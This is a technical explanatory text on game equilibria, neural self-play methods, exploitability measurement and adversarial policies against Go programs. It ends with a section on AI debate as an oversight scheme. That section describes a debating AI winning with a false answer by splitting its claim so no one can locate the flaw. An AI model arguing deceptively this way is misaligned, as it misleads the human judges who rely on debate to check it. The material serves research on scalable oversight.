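The minimax theorem applies to mixtures of networks, but a single pair of networks may have no equilibrium. Suppose the first player sends two bits and the second guesses one bit. The first player scores 1 if the two bits are equal and differ from the guess, and 0 otherwise. Sending 00 half the time and 11 half the time wins half the games against any guess, and the value of the game is 1/2.

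Now suppose the first player's network outputs a separate probability of 1 for each bit, p₁ and p₂, and draws the bits independently. It wins with probability p₁p₂ against a guess of 0 and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) against a guess of 1. It can guarantee a win probability of at most 1/4, by setting both p₁ and p₂ to 1/2. The second player can't hold it below 1/2, because against any fixed guessing probability, either a network that always sends 00 or one that always sends 11 wins at least half the games. Every pair of networks therefore has a duality gap of at least 1/4. A mixture of the two constant networks can close the gap, and so can a single network that chooses the second bit after seeing the first.

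Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, bound the number of networks a mixture needs to come within ε of optimal. For payoffs with a range of 1, the bound is about 4p/ε² times a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of parameters in the opponent's network. With 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 40 million networks before the logarithmic factor.

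A single wide network can stand in for a mixture of smaller networks by using a random input to select which one to run. Gidel and colleagues use this to prove that some pair of networks is within ε of equilibrium, provided that the payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy and the opponents are much smaller networks. If the players' networks have p parameters, the guarantee covers opponents with about ε√p parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is only about 1,000. The theorem doesn't show that training would find the pair.

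### Training as a min-max problem

A network's payoff is usually neither convex nor concave in its parameters. Gradient descent still works fairly well when a single network minimises a loss. It takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to reach a point where no small step helps much. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that the problem can be far harder with two opposed players.

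In a local equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by moving its parameters a short distance. If that distance is small enough relative to the curvature of the payoff, a local equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that resemble finding the end of a path through an exponentially large graph. The end must exist, but no known polynomial-time algorithm always finds it. If players may move any distance, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, if one player picks x and the other picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x − y)², one player always wants to move closer and the other farther away. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists when players may move any distance is NP-hard.

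Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that an algorithm limited to querying the payoff and its gradient may need a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters to find a local equilibrium. This lower bound relies on no unproved assumption.

Their proof uses joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Networks in self-play have no such constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the hardness result to payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, but still used joint constraints. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each parameter can independently take any value between 0 and 1.

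The earlier proofs needed joint constraints to keep the two players' choices close together. Without those constraints, if one player gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore encode two hard problems in one game. Each node of a circuit is represented by a group of variables from both players. The node's value is 1 if the players' variables are far apart and 0 if they are close. At any local equilibrium, either the circuit's values are consistent, which solves the first problem, or the players' variables are close where they should be far apart, which solves the second.

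These worst-case results don't show that the networks developers train in practice are hard to optimise. But even a local equilibrium can be far from a true one. Suppose a player sends a 100-bit message and gets a payoff of 1 if every bit is one, and otherwise 0.1 times the share of bits that are zero. A network with one probability per bit starts with every probability at 1/2. Its chance of sending all ones is 2^−100, so the gradient pushes each bit towards zero, and training ends at all zeros with a payoff of 0.1. No small change to the probabilities then raises the payoff, although switching to all ones would raise it by 0.9.

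Training is easier in games with hidden convexity, where the payoff is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, even though it is neither in their parameters. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that training two-layer networks in certain games of this kind reaches an ε-equilibrium with high probability, in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ε). The players must take turns making gradient steps, because simultaneous steps can diverge. Each player's objective must also include a strongly convex penalty, such as a regularisation term.

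Hidden convexity alone doesn't guarantee that training reaches equilibrium, because a network's outputs may stop responding to its parameters. Suppose each player in matching pennies shows heads with probability sin²θ. If both start at θ = 0, they always show tails and both gradients are zero, so training stops with an exploitability of 1. A small random push would restart training here, but Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite constructions where training converges to spurious optima.

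Random starting weights and very wide networks keep the outputs responsive, because the weights in such wide networks stay close enough to their starting values. The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training inputs and d is the input dimension. With 1,000 inputs of dimension 100 and all constants set to 1, each network needs 10 million hidden units.

The result is also hard to apply to games with 2^100 messages. The payoff is linear in the probabilities of whole messages, so the network would need 2^100 outputs. One output per bit isn't enough, because the payoff is generally not linear in the bit probabilities, as the product p₁p₂ in the two-bit game shows.

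### Positions that training rarely visits

Suppose a network loses one point by misplaying a position that self-play reaches once in a million games, because the opponent rarely makes the move that leads there. The mistake lowers the network's average score in training by 0.000001 points per game, but a new opponent who always makes that move wins a point every game. A low average training error therefore doesn't imply low exploitability.

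In exact counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), this kind of mistake corrects itself. The opponent's regret for not making the move that exploits it grows until the opponent starts making that move, and the player then learns to respond. With sampling and networks, this happens only if the move is sampled during training and the opponent's network's estimates reflect the gain.

Random exploration gives every move some chance of being tried, but a particular sequence of moves can still be very unlikely. El Jaafari (2025) notes in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that if players explore with probability ε at each decision and have A actions, the guaranteed probability of sampling a particular path of d moves is (ε/A)^d. For ε = 0.1, three actions and ten moves, it is about 2 × 10^−15.

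### How errors carry over

Small errors in best responses do limited harm to the final result. Suppose the row player uses a no-regret algorithm and the column player's reply in each round is within δ of a best response:

u(x_t, y_t) ≤ min over y of u(x_t, y) + δ

Averaging over all rounds gives

average of u(x_t, y_t) ≤ min over y of u(x̄, y) + δ

because the average of the minimums can't exceed the minimum of the average. The column player's average regret is therefore at most δ. The duality gap is the sum of the two average regrets, so if the row player's is R₁,

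gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ R₁ + δ

If best responses fall short by at most δ, the gap is at most R₁ + δ, compared with R₁ for exact best responses. For example, if R₁ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15. The same argument works if δ is the average shortfall over all rounds, so a few poor replies raise the bound only slightly. In double oracle, both players' best responses can fall short, so if the algorithm stops because neither response improves on an exact equilibrium of the restricted game, the gap in the full game is at most 2δ.

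These bounds are useful only if δ is small. If only one of 2^100 possible messages wins and training doesn't find it, δ can be 1. A developer also can't measure δ without knowing the payoff of a true best response.

Errors in copying the average strategy have a similar effect. Let d be the total variation distance between a player's true average strategy and the copy, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of pure strategies. If payoffs span a range Δ, replacing the average with the copy raises the gap by at most Δd. In a game tree, if the copy is off by at most τ at every decision and the player makes H decisions per game, d is at most Hτ. An error of 1% at each of ten decisions can thus raise the gap by up to 10% of the payoff range. The bound requires this accuracy at every position an opponent can reach, not just on average over the training data.

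### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which replaces both parts of fictitious play with networks. One network uses reinforcement learning to predict the payoff of each action, and so approximates a best response to the opponent's average play. The other uses supervised learning to imitate the agent's own past best responses, and its output is the average strategy.

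Each agent mostly plays its average strategy so that its opponent can learn to respond to it. But if it always did, it would produce no best-response moves for its average-strategy network to imitate. In their main experiments on Leduc poker, Heinrich and Silver had each agent use its best-response network in a tenth of the games.

The second network needs examples from the whole of training. In the rock-paper-scissors run of fictitious play described earlier, both players choose rock in rounds 901 to 961. By round 961, a memory of the last 50 moves would contain only rock. A network that imitated this memory perfectly would have an exploitability of 1, whereas the true average has an exploitability of about 0.02. Heinrich and Silver instead use reservoir sampling, which gives every past move an equal chance of being in the memory. When they tried a sliding window of recent moves on Leduc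 poker, training diverged.

Leslie and Collins's version of fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses, but only if the errors shrink to zero over time, which network training doesn't guarantee. Learning can also be slow. In a matching pennies test in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019), ordinary fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while the neural version needed more than 3,000.

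### Deep CFR and its error bound

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep CFR, which uses a network to predict regrets instead of storing one for every information set. In each iteration, the algorithm makes K partial traversals of the game tree with external sampling, adds the regrets it observes to a memory, and trains a new network on that memory. Regret matching then turns the network's predictions into the next strategy. In the paper's experiments, a network with 98,948 parameters covered a poker game with more than a billion information sets.

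For a player with M information sets, at most A actions at each and a payoff range of Δ, the following bound holds after T iterations with probability at least 1 − ρ:

average regret ≤ (1 + √2/√(ρK)) · Δ · M · √A / √T + 4M · √(A · Δ · ε_L)

The first term is the ordinary CFR bound multiplied by a factor for sampling noise. With ρ = 0.05 and K = 10,000, that factor is only about 1.06. In the second term, ε_L is the amount by which the network's mean squared error on the stored regrets exceeds the lowest that any function could achieve. The second term doesn't shrink as T grows.

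The bound is far too loose to explain good results in large games. With M = 10^9, A = 3 and Δ = 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 requires an excess error of about 2 × 10^−24. The proof also assumes that the memory never fills up, which it ensures by requiring room for K · M · T samples. With the same M and 10,000 traversals in each of 450 iterations, that is 4.5 × 10^15 samples, while Brown and colleagues stored 40 million per player.

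Their experiments fit the division into two terms. Fewer traversals slowed learning but did not change the final exploitability, while fewer training steps per network raised it. Continuing to train one network, instead of training a new one from scratch in each iteration, raised final exploitability by about 50%. They suspect that a single network gets stuck in poor local minima as its target changes.

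The effect of a prediction error also depends on how the player turns regrets into a strategy. If the true regrets are 0.01 for one action and 0 for another, regret matching always chooses the first. An error of 0.01 in each prediction can make it always choose the second. A softmax rule, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^regret, would choose each action about half the time in both cases. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright, 2019) found that regret matching does better when prediction errors are small, while softmax can do better when they are large.

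### Imitating the average, or storing every network

The Deep CFR bound applies to the true average of the strategies used in training. Deep CFR approximates that average with a second network trained on a memory of past strategies, and the bound doesn't include this network's errors.

*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) proves that the network trained to copy the average strategy can be wrong even if all the regret predictions are perfect. A limited number of game-tree traversals may miss a position that a past strategy would sometimes reach, so the memory used to train the copy has no record of what that strategy would do there.

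His alternative, Single Deep CFR, keeps the regret network from every iteration. Before each game, the player draws one network at random, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and uses it until the game ends. This reproduces the weighted average of the stored strategies exactly, although errors in the regret networks remain. Storing 25,000 networks of the size used in Deep CFR takes only about 10 gigabytes.

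Steinberger compared Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR on a poker game, using the same regret networks for both. At the first decision, the absolute differences between their action probabilities added up to 0.012 on average. After five player actions, the total was 0.175. Deep CFR's imitation of the average strategy was therefore least accurate deep in the tree, where training data are scarcer. The comparison covered only positions that Single Deep CFR's strategy reached against a random opponent, so it may understate the differences elsewhere.

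Later methods mainly reduce the noise in the regret samples. *DREAM* (2020) uses a learned estimate of each position's value as a baseline, which makes it practical to learn from single sampled games. ESCHER, as Xu and colleagues describe it, avoids dividing payoffs by small sampling probabilities. Xu and colleagues' own method approximates discounted CFR, which is hard to reproduce from a memory of all past samples. They train each new network to match the previous network's discounted predictions plus the latest samples. This speeds up learning in their tests, but errors in one network can pass to the next, whereas Deep CFR trains each network directly on the stored samples.

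## How exploitable trained players are when measured

Theoretical error bounds for neural networks are too loose to show how well a particular network plays, so researchers must measure it. Measuring exploitability exactly requires a best response to the trained player in each seat, and a computer can find one only if it can work through the whole game.

### Exact exploitability

The calculation holds the trained player's strategy fixed and works backward from the opponent's last decisions. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights every payoff by the probability that chance and the trained player make the choices leading to it, adds up the weighted payoffs for each action, and keeps the action with the highest total. That total becomes the payoff for reaching the information set when the calculation moves back to the previous decision. Doing this for both seats gives the duality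 gap, and so the exploitability. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but it has to cover every position, including those almost never reached in play.

For a long time, researchers reported exact exploitability mainly for very small games such as Leduc hold'em, which has fewer than a thousand information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games test the wrong skill, because a network sees the same few positions repeatedly and only has to learn precise action probabilities for them, while in a large game it has to play well in positions it has never seen.

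They therefore wrote a program that takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware to calculate exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. It uses a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree and generates payoffs as it needs them. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for this research, ran out of memory on all five games even with 256 gigabytes.

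One of the games is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board where players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to play in an occupied cell chooses again under the standard rules, but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

Exact exploitability calculations are still rare for games as large as limit hold'em, which has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, and the strategy measured in that game was stored as a table. A neural network has to run once for each information set, which for limit hold'em would take about 160 days at a million evaluations per second.

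### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues used the five games to test whether generic policy gradient methods can match the neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A policy gradient method adjusts a network's parameters to make moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. The three they tested were proximal policy optimization (PPO), phasic policy gradient and magnetic mirror descent. They compared these with neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the CFR-based ESCHER and regularised Nash dynamics.

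The researchers tried 50 configurations of each algorithm, or 350 in total, varying settings such as the learning rate. They ran each configuration three times on each game, for 5,250 runs. The best of 50 configurations usually scores well partly by luck, so they ran the five best for each game and algorithm ten more times, for another 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took over 345,000 processor hours.

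None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic policy gradient methods. ESCHER was far behind in every game and PSRO in most of them. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics sometimes came close to the policy gradient methods or equalled them. Matches between the trained networks gave a similar ranking.

The paper shows most of the networks' exploitability in charts, but it gives numbers for PSRO and for several exact algorithms that store the strategy in a table. The exact algorithms in the table below ran for 512 iterations. The fifth column gives the exploitability that a tenth of the PSRO configurations matched or beat.

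| Game | Value to first player | Discounted CFR, exact | Fictitious play, exact | PSRO networks, best tenth | PSRO networks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 1.00 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.38 | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.55 | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

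Rudolph and colleagues report that players trained with magnetic mirror descent have an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, so a worst-case opponent would win about 60% of games against a player with an exploitability of 0.20, counting draws as half a win.

Exact discounted CFR was about 200 times less exploitable than policy gradients in abrupt dark Hex. The study therefore shows only that policy gradients are better than a neural adaptation of CFR, not that they are better than CFR itself. When a table fits in memory, the exact algorithm is still far more accurate.

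Dark Hex is the game most like an S2P game, because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium, but other runs with the same settings didn't. At least half of the configurations ended with an exploitability of 1, which means a best-responding opponent would win every game from either seat.

### Why the specialised methods fell behind

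Fictitious play and double oracle need a new best response in every iteration. With a neural network, each response takes a full training run, so a budget of 10 million steps covers only a limited number. Giving PSRO up to 20 times as many training games per response made its best results worse in all four games, probably because longer training left time for fewer responses. In abrupt dark Hex, for example, the exploitability of the best tenth of results rose from 0.75 to 0.93.

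When CFR learns from single sampled games, its regret estimates are noisy, and networks learn poorly from them. ESCHER reduces the noise, but it has to collect its data by choosing moves uniformly at random, so the data may include too few of the positions that matter in good play.

PPO works much like magnetic mirror descent, with an entropy bonus in place of the magnet. Its poor reputation in games with hidden information may come from badly chosen settings. Rudolph and colleagues found that entropy bonus weights between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01.

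The evidence has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar, and the study tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so a longer study might rank them differently. The researchers also expected the specialised methods to lose, which could have biased how they tuned them, so they published the results of every run.

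### Averaging a network's parameters

An entropy bonus pulls a player towards playing every move equally often, including useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls the network towards a moving average of its own past parameters. Once the network stops making a bad move, the averaged network gradually stops making it too.

They tested this on three small games and on enlarged versions that Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. In an enlarged game, a player makes a move by walking across a grid to the square that represents it, and forfeits if time runs out first. Most sequences of steps end in a forfeit, so good strategies are hard to find. Exact exploitability is still easy to calculate because opponents can't see each other walk. Only the probability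 of ending on each square matters, and these probabilities convert the network's strategy into one for the small game.

The table compares the exploitability of two versions of PPO. One uses an entropy bonus, reduced on the better of two schedules, and the other is pulled towards the moving average.

| Game | Entropy bonus | Moving average, latest network | Moving average, averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
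| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Enlarged rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Enlarged Kuhn poker | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Enlarged Goofspiel | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

The differences in ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors aren't statistically significant. In the other games, the averaged network was at least as good as the latest one and clearly better than PPO with an entropy bonus. This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two networks can produce a strategy unlike either. Averaging plausibly works here because successive versions from a single training run are similar enough, but no theorem guarantees this.

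These results also show how imprecise networks can be in games that linear programming solves almost instantly. Biased rock-paper-scissors has only three possible moves, yet no method got its average exploitability below 0.24, even with hundreds of trial settings.

### Lower bounds from trained opponents

Nobody can compute a best response in full-size Go or Stratego. Researchers can instead freeze the trained player and train an adversary to beat it. The adversary can't earn more than a best response would, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and the adversary wins a share w of its games, with half of them in each seat, then

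exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

A win rate of 97% means exploitability is at least 0.94. A win rate of 50% or less gives no information, because exploitability is never below zero.

A successful adversary proves that a player is exploitable, but the player may still be exploitable if the adversary fails, because the adversary's training may have missed the weakness.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used search and reinforcement learning to train an adversary to exploit a given player. In small games, their estimate of the player's exploitability converged to the exact value. In large games, the adversary learned to exploit weak and strong players, including an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games.

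Their method generalises local best response, a poker test that Lisý and Bowling introduced in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). The test uses a poker program's strategy for every hand it could hold to work out which hands it is likely to have. It then compares a few options, such as folding, calling or betting the size of the pot, assuming that both players will only call from then on. This is much weaker than a true best response, but fast enough for no-limit hold'em.

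Even this simple opponent won heavily. Every program tested, including the second- and third-placed programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, was substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Programs that grouped similar cards lost over 3 big blinds per hand. Programs that distinguished all the cards did better, but had to simplify the betting so much that they were still highly exploitable.

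*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to how these programs handle bets missing from their simplified game. The program has to treat such a bet as one that is included, and an opponent can exploit the difference. Competitors who bet in expected ways would never reveal this weakness, so a program could finish near the top of a competition and still lose more to the right opponent than it would by always folding.

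### Winning records in Stratego and Generals.io

Recent self-play programs have beaten the best humans in games with far more hidden information than poker. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which gives more than 10^33 possible arrangements. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) trained a Stratego program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. It learns by self-play with a policy gradient method in which regularisation and updates both start strong and weaken together, which damps the cycling that hidden information causes.

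Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship, it also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar success with an even simpler method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players move armies across a grid at the same time, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent learned through PPO with an entropy bonus, always playing against the current version of itself. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

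The agent then played for two months on the game's public ladder and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two strongest human players, its records were 189–67 and 32–18.

The deployed network used a moving average of the parameters, as in Maidment and colleagues' experiments. In direct matches, the averaged version was weaker than the latest one for the first few thousand training iterations. After that, it was stronger by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged version retains useful responses to opponents that no longer appear in self-play.

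Neither result measures exploitability. A human who loses most games shows only that the program's exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every player. Because Niemeijer was free to adapt, the Stratego result is more informative than a match against an unprepared opponent, but 20 games are very few for finding an unusual weakness, and a trained adversary might play millions. The Generals.io agent faced many more opponents, but they were trying to win with good general play, and most had no reason to study this one agent. These records are strong evidence that the programs will beat human players, but they don't establish how either would do against a worst-case opponent.

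### Adversaries for superhuman Go programs

Go programs had similarly impressive records. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs were much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. A later version could win even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

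The adversary can beat KataGo, which normally beats humans, but it loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a loop of stones, then surrounds the loop. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the loop. One of the researchers learned this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo probably fails here because self-play rarely produces such loops, and its general knowledge of Go doesn't carry over to them. The need to randomise doesn't explain the failure, because Go has an optimal deterministic strategy.

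Researchers have tried several defences. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of self-play games from positions with loops. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of these attacked differently. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

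Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version beat every adversary from earlier rounds but remained vulnerable to the last adversary and to a newly trained one. Similarly, in the game of naming the larger number, a player can learn to beat every past opponent and still lose to the next.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer trained by self-play. The transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional network isn't the cause. The researchers suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

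The table shows the adversaries' results and the lower bounds they imply, assuming that each adversary played both colours equally often. The fourth row comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Go program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Loop | 4,096 | 97% | 0.94 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 0.82 |
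| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% | 0 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 0 |
| Transformer program | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

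A bound of zero isn't reassuring, because a superhuman program should almost never lose to an opponent with such a crude strategy, let alone in 42% of games.

The attacks also took little computation compared with the defences. The new adversary against the nine-round version needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, and the gift attack needed 6%. But resisting a known attack is easy. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think faster ways of finding attacks may make a complete defence possible. They also suggest PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, but they didn't test either on Go.

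More recent evidence from human players is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). His estimated advantage before the deciding game was 18.5 points. Even a perfect player might lose from such a position, so the result doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable. Shin doubts that he could beat it consistently on these terms.

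According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream a month later that the strongest programs lose to deliberately chaotic play, even with a nine-stone head start. His claim fits the earlier findings, but the report includes no game records or win rates, so it doesn't show how often the method works against current programs.

### Search during play

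Many game programs search ahead before choosing a move, which could correct some of their network's mistakes. In Go, more search clearly helps against a fixed adversary. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 65,536 positions per move reduced one adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%. Developing an attack also takes more computation, because the adversary has to train against a slower opponent. Raising the nine-round version's search from 256 to 1,024 positions per move slightly more than quadrupled the adversary's computation.

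However, a fixed adversary's win rate can fall while exploitability stays the same, because exploitability is measured against the best possible opponent for the program, including its search. Search made these programs harder to exploit in practice, but some of the stronger adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained still won more than half their games when the programs searched 65,536 positions per move.

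In games with hidden information, a simple search can even make a player more exploitable. Suppose a matching pennies player who wins when the coins match has a network that chooses heads exactly half the time, which is optimal, but a model of the opponent that predicts heads 51% of the time. A search that picks the move with the highest expected payoff would always choose heads, and an opponent who noticed could win every round.

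Ataraxos avoids this by treating search as one more small training step. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move for several of these predictions. It then shifts probability towards the moves that did well, as in self-play, instead of always choosing the best one. In the matching pennies example, a multiplicative weights step of size 0.1 would raise the probability of heads only from 0.5 to 0.501. A worst-case opponent could then gain just 0.002 per round.

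Earlier poker programs used search methods that track every hand a player might hold. That is practical for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but not for the 10^33 arrangements in Stratego. Ataraxos samples a few possibilities instead, which lets its search scale to much larger games. Sokota and colleagues expect the search step to improve play for the same reasons that training steps do, but their matches don't compare the program's exploitability with and without search.

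Search also makes exploitability much harder to measure exactly, because the best-response calculation needs the program's move probabilities at every information set. Abrupt dark Hex has 27 million information sets, so measuring a program that searches for one second per move just once would take about 316 days of computation.

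## Whether the guarantee survives when the players are learned

The guarantee of a judged game applies to a trained system only if five premises hold: near-equilibria give the right answer, the players can compute them, training finds them, the remaining exploitability is below the tolerance, and the deployed strategy is the one the theorem covers. Debate is a good test case because it has a detailed theory for players with limited computing power and researchers have started to train language models on it. When OpenAI announced debate in 2018, it compared the planned training with that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play.

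### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The original theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a liar can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem after seeing it in their experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from the Miller-Rabin test, which is fast, that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice still claims that x is prime, arguing that no number from 2 to √x divides it. She splits that range into ten intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to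 factor x to know which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for the numbers that cryptography relies on. If he guesses, Alice splits the interval he chose into ten more. For a 2,048-bit x, the probability that guessing leads to the factor is about 2^−1024.

Alice therefore wins almost every debate with a false answer, and training gives her no incentive to prefer the true one. The second premise fails if Bob may use any strategy, because he can't compute the winning one. If the game includes only strategies that the players can compute, the first premise fails instead, because lying is then part of an equilibrium. In this example the judge could run the Miller-Rabin test too, but there is no such quick test for the questions people would want debated.

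### Writing out the whole argument

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making Alice write out every step. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Alice's false argument about x now fails because she can't write out a separate check for each of 2^1024 numbers.

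One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists every study she found, with her reasons for including or excluding it. If Bob objects to one exclusion, the judge looks only at that study.

The drawback is that Alice has to produce the entire argument in a form a person could check. For a software project, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long to write down even when a much shorter version would be enough for an AI. Splitting the argument recursively avoids this problem but allows obfuscation again.

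Human judgement is also noisy. The 2023 paper handles this by having Alice state the probability that a person would agree with a step, and having the judge estimate that probability by asking repeatedly. The number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but the protocol's constants put it at about 20 million, even assuming that errors in single judgements don't grow as they pass through the argument. The proof probably doesn't need constants that large.

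### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
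3. Bob gives probabilities for the truth of the subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines what they imply for the claim above them, and the protocol compares the result with his earlier probability. Alice gains the difference if she predicted the right direction and loses it if she predicted the wrong one.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the players repeat the second and third steps for it.
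5. After d rounds, Alice says in which direction Bob's probability for the last claim is wrong, a human judges that claim, and the protocol compares the probability with the verdict.

If neither player can find the flaw, Bob now does well. In the prime example, he can say that x is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, each equally likely to be the one. These statements are consistent, and they give each interval a 0.9 probability of being free of factors. If Alice chooses an interval without knowing where the factor is, she gains nothing on average by calling 0.9 too high or too low.

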